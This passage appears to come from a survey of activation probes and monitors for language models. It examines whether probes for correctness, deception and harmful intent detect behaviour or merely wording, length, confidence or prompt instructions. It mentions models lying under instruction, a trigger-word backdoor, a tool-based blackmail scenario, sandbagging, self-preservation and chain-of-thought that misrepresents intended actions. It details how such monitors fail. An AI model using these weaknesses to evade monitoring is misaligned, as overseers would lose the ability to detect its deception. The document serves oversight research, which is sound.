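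Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict correctness. For the larger model, it wrongly rated 47 per cent of near misses as likely to be correct, compared with 81 per cent of failures caused by one step and a share of capability gaps within two percentage points of that. A probe that detected only difficulty should instead recognise capability gaps most easily, because the model almost never solves those problems. One possible reason for these results is that a model that makes the same mistake every time shows no sign of doubt. Some problems may also have a wrong reference answer, so even sound reasoning would count as a failure.

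With an overall AUROC of 0.81, the probe predicted correctness about as well as many published probes, but it did not behave like a detector of difficulty. After adjusting for difficulty, length, the position of the answer and the model's initial chance of success, Subhnil and colleagues still found that it missed failures caused by a single step more often than near misses, by 12.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller. But a second probe, trained differently on the same activations, reversed the order for the larger model, so these errors reflect how the researchers trained the probe more than what the activations contain.

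### Separating knowledge from the training cutoff

The difficulty of a factual question depends largely on whether the model learned the fact in training. Kazei (2026) points out in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that many tests of correctness probes combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Nearly all the correct answers then concern the earlier period, so a probe can predict correctness by detecting that a question mentions a recent year.

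Kazei's benchmark, ConfabQA, adds obscure questions about the past, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answers were probably in the training data, but a small model often gets them wrong. The benchmark has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62.2 per cent of the well-known questions correctly, 33.3 per cent of the obscure ones and 19.5 per cent of those about events after the cutoff.

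The probe used activations from the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Kazei compared its accuracy with four baselines that used no activations. One used the words of the question, and another used properties such as its length and any year it mentioned. A third added the subject area, and the fourth also included whether Kazei had classed the question as well known, obscure or recent. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

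| Questions | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Best baseline | Probe | Gain over best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
| Before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 points |
| Obscure only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |

On questions from before the cutoff, the probe beats simple guessing by 32 points but the best baseline by only 3. All three differences from the best baseline are no larger than the variation between parts of the data. Comparing the probe only with guessing would greatly overestimate what the activations contribute.

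On samples from two larger collections of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Size does not explain the difference, because the gain for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it tended to get wrong. When Kazei trained Llama's probe on one of the three datasets and tested it on another, the probe kept an average of 81 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

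The probe behind these gains scored the question rather than the attempt. The model answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next token, and the probe used activations from before that answer. Repeated attempts at the same question would all have received the same score. Llama's activations therefore seem to carry information about whether it can answer correctly, which the baselines could not get from the wording. In Bulut's terms this is still difficulty, but for one particular model. Such a probe would suit a system that decides whether to answer at all or, like the routers described earlier, which model should answer.

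The baselines may also have been too weak. The word-based one ignored any word that occurred in only one question, which would exclude many names of people and places. It therefore had little information about how famous those people and places were, whereas a language model's training data contains well-known names far more often than obscure ones. Some of Llama's gain could come from the familiarity of the names. Kazei acknowledges that a general text classifier might do better than these baselines.

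The probes predicted refusals better than correct answers. Kazei took the questions that a model had failed to answer correctly and tested whether a probe could predict if the model would refuse or make something up. The probe beat the best baseline by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Kazei argues that this is expected because the model itself produces the refusal, so its activations must encode it at some point. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts outside the model, which the model need not represent.

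## Whether activations add to the confidence, length and text of the output

On Kirin's logic questions, a classifier that read the opening words of an attempt predicted its outcome about as well as a probe did. Someone without access to a model's activations can still read its output and measure its length, and some providers also reveal the probabilities the model gave to its words. A probe that only reproduces this information may be convenient, but its success is not evidence that the activations contain anything more.

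Comparing the AUROCs of a probe and a visible measure, such as output length, doesn't show whether the probe adds information. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.80 and their scores are normally distributed. If the scores are uncorrelated within both the positive and the negative cases, the best combination of the two has an AUROC of 0.88. With a correlation of 0.5 in each group, it is 0.83, and with 0.9 it is only 0.81. A researcher therefore has to combine the two measures, or remove the visible measure's effect from the probe's score, and see what changes.

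### Confidence

Carmichael studied how well activations predict a model's loss on each token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.9 and the actual next token only 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, which is far higher than the model's confidence would suggest.

Carmichael first fitted a regression that predicts loss from two controls, the highest next-token probability and the overall size of the activation. Carmichael then trained a linear probe on the activations of one layer to identify tokens with a higher loss than the regression predicted. Finally, Carmichael calculated the partial rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, using the same two controls.

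These controls reduced the correlation on GPT-2 by about half, to 0.282. Controlling for the same two variables with a small neural network, which can fit nonlinear relations, left 0.289, so a curved relation between confidence and loss doesn't explain the remaining correlation. Adding a control for the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which depends on all of them and not only the highest, lowered the correlation to 0.196, so the probe had still been partly measuring the model's uncertainty.

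The strictest control was a neural network that predicted loss from activations at the last layer, which the model uses to compute its next-token probabilities. With this prediction among the controls, the correlation for a probe on layer 8 of GPT-2 fell from 0.290 to 0.099. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger model, making the network eight times as wide removed no more of the signal. The middle layers therefore seem to contain a little information about errors that such networks cannot recover from the last layer.

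On 12 of 13 models, the two basic controls removed between 49 and 76 per cent of the correlation. On the other, Gemma 3 1B, they removed only 21 per cent. But a probe with random weights had a partial correlation of 0.213 on that model, more than half of the trained probe's 0.388, so much of the trained probe's apparent signal came from the general shape of the model's activations.

### Whether Carmichael's test is circular

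Carmichael used the same controls to create the labels and to score the probe, which might guarantee a positive result. Carmichael offers five checks against this.

| Check | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Replace the probe with simple statistics of the activations (GPT-2) | −0.110 to −0.002 |
| Apply the same procedure to Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 |
| Train the probe on web text instead of Wikipedia (Qwen 2.5 7B) | −0.029 |
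| Give the probe random weights | near zero, except on Gemma 3 1B |
| Shuffle the training labels (GPT-2) | 0.014, compared with 0.292 for real labels |

These results show that the procedure does not automatically produce a high score. They are less useful for ruling out that the probe learned confidence from the labels. Loss is not a linear function of confidence, so the regression leaves some trace of confidence in the labels, and the probe could learn it. Shuffling the labels destroys this trace, so a low score on shuffled labels can't rule this out. The nonlinear control tests for the problem more directly, and its result is reassuring for the two variables it covers. However, the fall to 0.196 with entropy shows that those two variables were not enough to capture confidence.

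Training on web text failed on five of the seven models that Carmichael tried, which is also a weakness of the method. The signal left after the controls depended heavily on the model, too. It was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 3B but 0.091 for the similarly sized Llama. In the Pythia family, it was 0.246 for the model with 1 billion parameters but only 0.106 for the one with 1.4 billion, and the last-layer control reduced the latter figure to 0.003. The larger Pythia model had reached 0.314 early in training, then lost most of that signal while its predictions continued to improve, so a better model is not necessarily easier to monitor in this way.

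### How many more errors the probe catches

A probe with a partial correlation of 0.28 might still be useful if it found errors that confidence missed. To test this on GPT-2, Carmichael flagged the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest probe scores and, separately, the 10 per cent with the lowest confidence. The errors that only the probe flagged made up 10.3 per cent of all errors. Replacing the probe with random flags would have given 8.1 per cent, because any second monitor unrelated to the first will find some errors that the first missed. When each monitor flagged 20 per cent of tokens, the figures were 14.4 per cent for the probe and 13.0 per cent for random flags.

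Carmichael's results on question answering also need to be compared with random flagging. Three chat models answered questions on reading comprehension, medicine and common misconceptions, and the probe and the confidence monitor each flagged a fifth of the answers. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, the errors that only the probe caught made up between 10.9 and 13.4 per cent of the total. Random flags would catch a fifth of the errors that confidence missed. If confidence caught 40 per cent of all errors, random flags would add another 12 per cent, so these figures alone don't show that the probe helped. Among confident answers to the questions about misconceptions, the probe separated true from false with AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57.

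Carmichael is an independent researcher, and the study is a preprint that covers models of up to 14 billion parameters. It also measures the loss on single tokens, not harmful conduct. Confidence may matter less for other kinds of probe. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, removing the influence of entropy hardly changed the results.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers is another visible sign of confidence, besides the probability of a single token. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) had eight model configurations answer 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice questions eight times each. Entropy at the answer token predicted correctness unreliably, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 for the same model on different benchmarks. The spread of the eight answers predicted it much more reliably, with average AUROCs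 between 0.828 and 0.879. A probe that improves on token probabilities may therefore add no information beyond the agreement between repeated answers, although the probe needs only one answer.

### Length

In Althoubi's data, longer answers were more often wrong. Length alone predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. These scores pool attempts at different problems, and harder mathematics problems take longer to work through, so length may largely reflect difficulty.

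Length can also explain the success of measures that seem to capture something else, such as doubt. Althoubi counted hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 mathematics problems. The count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807, but longer answers have room for more hedges. After Althoubi regressed length out of the count, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

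Dividing the number of hedges by the answer's length left a higher AUROC, 0.611. The two adjustments differ because a rate can still rise or fall with length, whereas the regression removes any linear relation between the number of hedges and length. An SAE feature labelled "hedging" could have the same problem. If a researcher adds up its activity over a whole answer, the total will usually grow with the answer's length, and the researcher can't tell this from the label, even a sensible one.

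*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares length with several published methods for detecting hallucinations when Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer factual questions. Two of the methods use activations but, unlike a probe, need no labelled examples. Eigenscore measures how much the activations differ between several answers to the same question, and effective rank measures how many dimensions the activations occupy. A third method, semantic entropy, measures how much the text of several answers differs in meaning. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three datasets. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct.

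| Predictor of hallucination | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Effective rank was hardly better than the length of one answer for either model, and Eigenscore was better only for Llama. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and effective rank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Two predictors with similar scores and such a high correlation usually add little to each other, as the calculation at the start of this section suggests. The study did not combine either method with length, so it is unclear how much either would add.

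### Graders that penalise long answers

Length can predict the label even when it is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025), whose argument Althoubi summarises, showed that AUROCs are distorted if both the grader's mistakes and the predictor depend on length. The predictor then scores higher by predicting the grader's mistakes.

For example, suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 80 of each are correct. Length does not predict errors, so its AUROC is 0.50. Now suppose the grader marks half of the correct long answers as wrong. That leaves 20 short answers and 60 long ones labeled wrong, and the AUROC of length rises to 0.71. A probe trained on these labels would also learn to detect length, because length predicts them. Testing the probe on new answers labeled by the same grader would not reveal the problem.

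Many studies of hallucination have used a grader of this kind. ROUGE measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, and researchers commonly count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below this threshold, whether or not they were true. Repeating sentences within Mistral's answers raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to as much as 0.964, although the facts in the answers had not changed.

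Changing the grader had a large effect on methods that use activations. On the same dataset, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.925 for Mistral when ROUGE graded the answers, but 0.678 when a language model did. Eigenscore fell from 0.873 to 0.669. The language model was probably the more accurate grader. On 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two graders disagreed, its agreement with human annotators was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

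Althoubi avoided most of this bias by accepting only answers that exactly matched the reference after standard formatting. Some bias remained in the multiple-choice results because the grader counted an answer as wrong if it could not identify the model's chosen option, and such answers tended to be longer.

### Matching the length of prompts

Instead of adjusting for length statistically, a researcher can make the compared texts equally long. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, did this for a proposed sign of deception called residual rank. To calculate it, one puts the activations of all tokens at one layer into a matrix and finds its singular values, which show how strongly the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Residual rank is the share of their sum that lies outside the eight largest:

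residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

Nyoma averages this over the layers. The hypothesis is that lying conflicts with the model's own knowledge, which spreads its activations over more directions. But longer texts also tend to score higher. A text with eight tokens or fewer has at most eight singular values, so its residual rank is zero.

In the length test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered questions about 20 geographical facts, once directly and once in a role-play that called for a false answer. The role-play prompts were longer, and their residual rank was 1.489 times as high. Nyoma then padded the direct questions with repeated "Note:" tokens until the lengths matched. The ratio fell to 1.326, but the role-play still had the higher rank for every fact. Prompt length therefore accounted for about a third of the original difference in rank.

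Residual rank may differ between prompts of equal length for reasons other than deception. It depends on the variety of the activations, and a role-play instruction, which contains many different words, adds more variety than one token repeated to the same length. A better control would be an equally long role-play in which the model tells the truth.

Nyoma came closer to this in another test, in which the model either had to mislead the user to win a game or had to help a teammate. The model made up its own lies, and the two kinds of prompt were nearly equal in length. Residual rank was higher for the lie in all 24 pairs from Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 from Phi-3-mini. Length is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the instructions also differed in wording.

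Length is harder to rule out as an explanation in Nyoma's experiment with GPT-2. One copy of the model had learned to give true answers normally and false ones after a trigger word. Another had learned only the false answers. When both answered falsely, the first copy had more than twice the residual rank of the second, which Nyoma attributes to the first having also learned the true answers. But the trigger word also lengthened the first copy's prompts, and even a few extra tokens can affect the rank when prompts are this short.

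### Tools that describe activations

A model computes its activations from the text and its own weights, so they contain no information beyond those two sources. Whether they add to the text depends on who or what is reading it. A probe is more likely to improve on a program that counts words than on a leading language model, which may notice most of what an expert would.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) evaluates three tools using a strong reader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, writes a description of an activation. The third lists the most active SAE features with their labels.

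The test is based on CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and searches for its cause by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function had parameters called "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the maximum. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

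Opus read the original transcript and estimated the probability that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. Edits that counted as effective had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and the others had changed it by at most 15. In some runs Opus could also query one of the tools several times. Over 1,294 predictions about Gemma, access to a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and every confidence interval included zero. The tools also did not help when the predictions were about a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made them.

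The tools' output sometimes led Opus to the right prediction, but about as often it was misleading or left out what mattered. The descriptions usually included the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but Opus could already see both in the transcript. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included a causal link between the two for only 0.6 per cent of the effective edits.

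This test favours the transcript reader. CHIVE finds causes by editing the prompt, so every cause it finds is visible in the text, but a concealed motive might not be. Karvonen and colleagues also point out, on Anthropic's alignment blog, that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. Anthropic uses the tools for harder questions, such as whether a model knew that its code concealed misbehaviour. But in most of the case studies in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic does not say what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so one generally cannot tell how much the tools contributed.

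### Activation oracles and nearby text

A weakness specific to activation oracles could explain part of this result. Much of their training is predicting the tokens near a given activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* argues that they can therefore answer many questions by recovering the nearby text and paraphrasing it, which the paper calls text inversion. For example, an oracle's answer that a model is thinking about deception may only reflect the word "deceive" a few tokens earlier.

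The paper describes three tasks in which nearby text could not help, and the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models performed at or near chance on all of them:

- When asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- It could not reliably recognise reasoning in which the model had changed its answer to please the user but never mentioned the user.
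- It could not identify what confused the model about a logic puzzle with missing information.

The oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model had abandoned a line of thought. But tests with edited text suggested that the correct explanations mostly repeated nearby keywords. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it may answer from general knowledge. In a case study on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge. The paper therefore recommends asking the oracle the same questions without activations to see how many it still gets right.

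The oracles did show some ability in settings closer to their training. They could detect small edits to a model's activations before those edits affected its text, which someone reading only the transcript could not have done. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the oracles by changing their training and giving them activations from more layers. They report that the oracles became much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

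### Where internal access seems to help

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also found activation oracles weaker than a text reader. On tests for sycophancy, lies, cheating on programming tasks and similar behaviour by Qwen3.6-27B, an oracle had an average AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.828 for a more capable model that read the transcript. But the researchers reached 0.907 by training Qwen itself to act as an observer as well, answering questions about the assistant's conduct. The observer has the same weights as the assistant, so it can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's replies.

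To test whether this access mattered, the researchers trained two larger models from other families on the same data. They scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Both also did worse than the transcript reader, which had no such training, so they may simply have been bad at the task, and this weakens the comparison. The observer also lost its lead when it reasoned before answering. Its average fell to 0.823, about the same as the transcript reader's under the same conditions.

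Karvonen and colleagues made a more balanced comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model did, so they found no sign that a model used private information about its own workings. However, the two studies tested different behaviours, and the observer's largest gains were in detecting sycophancy and the influence of irrelevant values on factual estimates. In such cases the model may have computed a different answer from the one it wrote.

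*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* compares ways of predicting whether a reasoning model will give an unsafe answer, using the chain of thought it writes beforehand. A linear probe on activations from the chain of thought did significantly better than people, highly capable language models and text classifiers, all of which relied on the text. The probe also worked well on early parts of the reasoning, and its advantage held across several model families and safety benchmarks. The paper attributes this advantage to reasoning that misrepresents what the model will do, which can mislead anyone who relies on the text.

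This does not contradict the results from CHIVE, because a probe can predict an unsafe answer without identifying its cause. This probe was trained on labelled examples to predict one outcome, whereas the tools in CHIVE had to help explain thousands of behaviours without any training on them.

The probe may also have had more information about the user's request than a text classifier given only the reasoning, which has to infer the request from it. Activations during the reasoning depend on all the preceding text, including the request, and some requests are much more likely than others to lead to an unsafe answer. A stronger baseline would be a classifier trained on both the request and the reasoning, with the same labels as the probe. If the probe still did better when comparing several answers to the same request, its advantage could not come from recognising dangerous requests.

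## Whether deception and intent probes read behaviour or wording

A probe for deception or harmful intent can classify texts correctly by recognising their wording or the kind of scene they describe. Researchers have no answer key for what a model or user intends, as they do for whether an answer is correct. They therefore create the examples with and without deception or harmful intent themselves, usually with contrasting prompts, so any other consistent difference between those prompts also correlates with the label.

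### How the two classes come to differ

Researchers usually build datasets for harmful-intent probes by combining harmful requests from one collection with harmless requests from another. Different people wrote the collections for different purposes, so the requests can differ in vocabulary, sentence form and length as well as in harmfulness.

For deception, the contrast between honest and deceptive replies often comes from the system prompt, as in Bajwa and Poesio's data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar put 1,000 factual questions to four Gemma 3 models, once with a prompt to answer honestly and once with a prompt to answer falsely. The two replies have the same topic but may differ in style. One question was about a hit single from a Diana Ross album. Under the honest prompt, the model named the song and added the year and its six weeks at number one. Under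 the deceptive prompt, it began with "Absolutely!", named the wrong song and praised the singer's voice.

Fitting a probe picks out whatever difference best separates the two classes, whether or not the researcher had it in mind. A change of tone throughout a reply may separate them better than one false name.

Some designs remove part of the problem. Bajwa and Poesio used the same reply in both conditions, and Nyoma padded prompts to the same length. But activations during the reply also depend on the system prompt, so a probe may detect the instruction to deceive even when the replies are identical.

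The scenario can differ too. *Position* notes that the deception benchmarks MASK and DeceptionBench rely on role-play, which makes deception hard to distinguish from following instructions. It suggests that deception probes may also respond to villainous characters, high-stakes vocabulary or negative sentiment. Its stress tests of published probes used only honest examples, so they can reveal false alarms of this kind but not missed lies.

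### Harmless requests in harmful form

Wang and colleagues tested whether probes for harmful requests respond to sentence form. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with harmless content, keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had classified at least 98.6 per cent of the original data correctly, but they classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the altered requests as harmless.

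GPT-4o then paraphrased altered requests from two of the collections, keeping their harmless meaning. The probes now classified between 83 and 100 per cent of them as harmless. In a separate test, the probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

The false alarms are good evidence that these probes depend on form and vocabulary. The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret, because a probe that classifies any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would recover in the same way. Probes trained on the ForbiddenQuestions collection did behave like this. They correctly classified 89 to 95 per cent of harmless requests from a new source, but at most 7.5 per cent of harmful requests from HarmBench, another collection. They may have learned to separate questions from instructions, as Smith and colleagues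 found in an early version of their data. Paraphrasing the harmful requests as well would have shown whether the probes could still detect harm in new words.

The replacement words may also have caused some of the false alarms. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals. In one of their examples, "launder money" became "lauder clothes". A language model may process such a phrase as a misspelling of the harmful one.

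Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether requests were harmful. The models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 per cent of the time, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. But they tested the models on the original collections, where counting words also works well. The models might have made some of the same mistakes as the probes on the altered requests.

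### Removing the predictive words

*The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models when researchers removed the most predictive words from the prompts.

An AUROC so far below 0.5 means the probe's ranking is reversed, and flipping its scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. Suppose a probe adds 3 points for alarming words and subtracts 1 for a blunt style that malicious prompts happen to share. Malicious prompts then score 2 and harmless ones 0, so the AUROC is 1. Without the alarming words, malicious prompts score −1 and harmless ones still score 0, so the AUROC falls to 0 even though the probe still separates the two groups perfectly.

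The fall therefore shows that the correct ranking depended on the removed words. It also shows that some other difference still separated the two classes almost completely, so the edited prompts were not a neutral test. Removing the words may have created this difference, for example by making malicious prompts shorter or less grammatical. A new probe trained on the edited prompts might score very well, perhaps for reasons unrelated to intent.

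Removing words can also change the correct label. A request for help making a bomb may no longer express harmful intent once the word "bomb" is gone.

The paper's other test avoids this problem by using pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary. For example, "How can I hide the knife from my brother before he attacks me?" has almost the same words as "How can I hide the knife from my brother before I attack him?" If two prompts contain exactly the same words, a classifier that only counts words must give them the same score, so its AUROC within such pairs is 0.5. Standard probes also showed weaknesses on this test. The researchers then trained probes on contrasting pairs, a method they call Contrastive Intent Probing. In a pilot, these probes were substantially more robust than standard ones on pairs with the same vocabulary.

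Matching the vocabulary rules out counts of individual words as an explanation, but phrases and word order can still reveal the label. In the example, a probe could associate "I attack" with the bad label without representing what the user wants.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in probes that score a text as it arrives. These probes often flagged harmless prompts that contained sensitive biological terms. The paper proposes a probe that must combine evidence from several parts of a text before flagging it, which reduces the influence of any single word.

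The same paper also has evidence that the probes do not need to see the usual spelling of alarming words. Probes trained on ordinary models reached an AUROC of up to 0.989 when applied, without retraining, to copies fine-tuned to use ciphers that replace individual characters. But a model that can read a cipher probably represents the hidden words internally, and a probe could respond to those words without detecting intent.

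### Deceptive answers in eight styles

Kumar ran a similar test on deception probes by changing the style of the answers. On the factual questions, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 for all four Gemma 3 models, which have between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Kumar then collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a small child, an academic or a sarcastic speaker.

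The average AUROC over the eight styles was 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the stylistic cues the probes had learned.

To see whether more varied training would help, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC on the four unseen styles.

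| Probe | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training data, original experiment | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Plain training data, second experiment | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Training data with four added styles | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Kumar attributes the collapse of the largest model's probe entirely to narrow training data. But in the second experiment that model's probe reached 0.92, also without varied training, after Kumar moved it from layer 27 to layer 34. Most of the recovery from 0.49 to 0.98 therefore came with the change of layer, and varied training added only about 0.06. Probes at both layers had scored almost perfectly on plain answers, so a researcher could not have known from those answers which one would fail.

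Kumar infers from the pattern of results that the original failures occurred because the probes relied on hedging, shorter answers and a changed register, but did not measure how much the scores depended on each property. A text classifier based on word frequencies scored only about 0.48 to 0.56 on the plain answers. This counts against the explanation, because hedging or a consistent change of register should have raised the classifier's score. Answer length could still have mattered, because classifiers of this kind usually adjust for it.

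The retrained probes probably did not depend on one register, because they scored highly on unfamiliar styles. Formal vocabulary, for example, would hardly appear in answers written in the voice of a small child. Style still had some effect, since the probes scored lowest on sarcastic answers for both models, at 0.937 and 0.932.

### The lie or the instruction to lie

In Kumar's style test, every honest prompt began with "Answer honestly" and every deceptive prompt told the model to give a false answer deliberately, whatever style followed. A probe that had learned to detect the effect of these instructions would therefore work on new styles without detecting lies.

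In 29 to 41 per cent of cases, the models' responses to the deceptive prompt still contained the correct answer. These failed lies make it possible to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the lie. Kumar compared the probe's performance on failed and successful lies. The AUROCs were 0.999 and 0.998 respectively for the model with 4 billion parameters, and 0.998 and 1.000 for the largest model. The probe thus detected the deceptive instruction, whether or not the answer was false.

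Kumar's check for successful lies was crude. For example, it counted a reply that mentioned "World War II" as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". But mistakes like this can hardly explain the result, because an AUROC of 0.998 on the failed lies means the probe ranked nearly all of them above the honest answers.

Detecting the instruction might still be useful for monitoring, since a model that tries to deceive and fails is also a concern. Kumar points out that the result is compatible with a probe that detects an intention to deceive. Distinguishing the intention from the instruction would require examples in which a model deceives without being told to.

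*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* addresses the same issue by training probes for Gemma 2 9B using prompts that named different kinds of deception. The scores from the prompts for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.97, while control probes formed a separate group. The high correlations make it unlikely that each probe had learned the particular words of its own prompt, and the control probes' separation makes it unlikely that any contrast between prompts would have produced the same scores. However, all six prompts name some way of misleading people, so the scores could correlate because the probes detect that shared instruction.

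### Uncertainty as an explanation

Lying might make a model less certain about its next word, and a deception probe might detect only that uncertainty. Kumar tested this by converting the activations at the probe's layer into next-token probabilities and calculating their entropy. Before collecting the data, Kumar predicted that if entropy explained the probes' scores, the correlation between the two would be above 0.8, and removing entropy's influence from the activations would lower the AUROC by more than 0.10.

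Across the four models and three kinds of deception, some correlations were positive and others negative, and none was larger than 0.454. Removing the linear influence of entropy also barely changed the AUROC. Uncertainty about the next word is therefore a poor explanation for these probes, although it explained much of the signal in Carmichael's.

Two plausible generic factors, entropy and register, account for little of what the better-trained probes detect. Together with the results on unfamiliar styles, this is evidence for the property view, but the instruction in the prompt remains a serious alternative explanation.

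### Warning before the model acts

A probe would be especially useful if it could warn that a model is about to do something harmful. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods for this, each on a different model, and none was a reliable monitor.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a direction perfectly separated the activations of a fine-tuned version from those of the base version, with an AUROC of 1.000. But its score never crossed the warning threshold in the 143 contexts examined before the assistant's turn, or in the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe beginning to an answer that researchers had supplied. Telling two versions of a model apart is evidently a different task from predicting what either will do. Zero warnings could also result from a threshold that is wrong for new contexts, so these counts alone don't establish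 that the scores contain no information.

Fomin and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of such unsafe beginnings. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's later behaviour reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained on one subject area and tested on another, five of the six combinations showed no benefit.

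A probe that only recognised the subject area could produce a similar AUROC. Suppose the model continues unsafely in every case from one area and in half of the cases from another area of equal size. Two-thirds of the unsafe continuations then come from the first area, and all the safe ones come from the second. A score based only on the area ranks the unsafe continuations from the first area above every safe one, and ties those from the second area with the safe ones. Its AUROC is therefore 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 0.83. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, the same as always predicting an unsafe continuation.

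The third method used directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The emotion scores made sense as descriptions of the text. But when two versions of the scenario began the same way, the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed.

This last result follows from the fact that such models process text from left to right, so activations on the shared beginning cannot depend on what comes later. It still limits monitoring, because before the texts diverge a probe can only estimate how risky the situation is. Fomin and colleagues also added the emotion directions to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The effects looked less specific when compared with the effects of directions for unrelated subjects such as cats, weather and sport. Successful steering with an emotion direction is therefore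 weak evidence that the emotion matters, much as a gene signature has to be compared with random genes before its result means much.

### Probes for signs of misalignment

*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* reports better results, using more varied training data and dividing misbehaviour into smaller parts. Its 18 indicators are thought processes that may accompany behaviours such as strategic deception, deliberate underperformance and self-preservation. The researchers used an automated system to generate multi-turn training conversations, and fitted linear probes to detect the indicators in a model's activations.

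The probes were tested on established misalignment benchmarks, conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and natural harmless conversations. Their AUROC across five kinds of misbehaviour was 0.935, similar to that of a strong language model acting as a judge. They also raised few false alarms on ordinary conversations.

A probe that relied on wording peculiar to its training conversations could not have achieved such a score on data from several other sources. Nor can the probe be reacting to features common in normal use, such as long answers or technical vocabulary, because its false alarm rate would then be higher.

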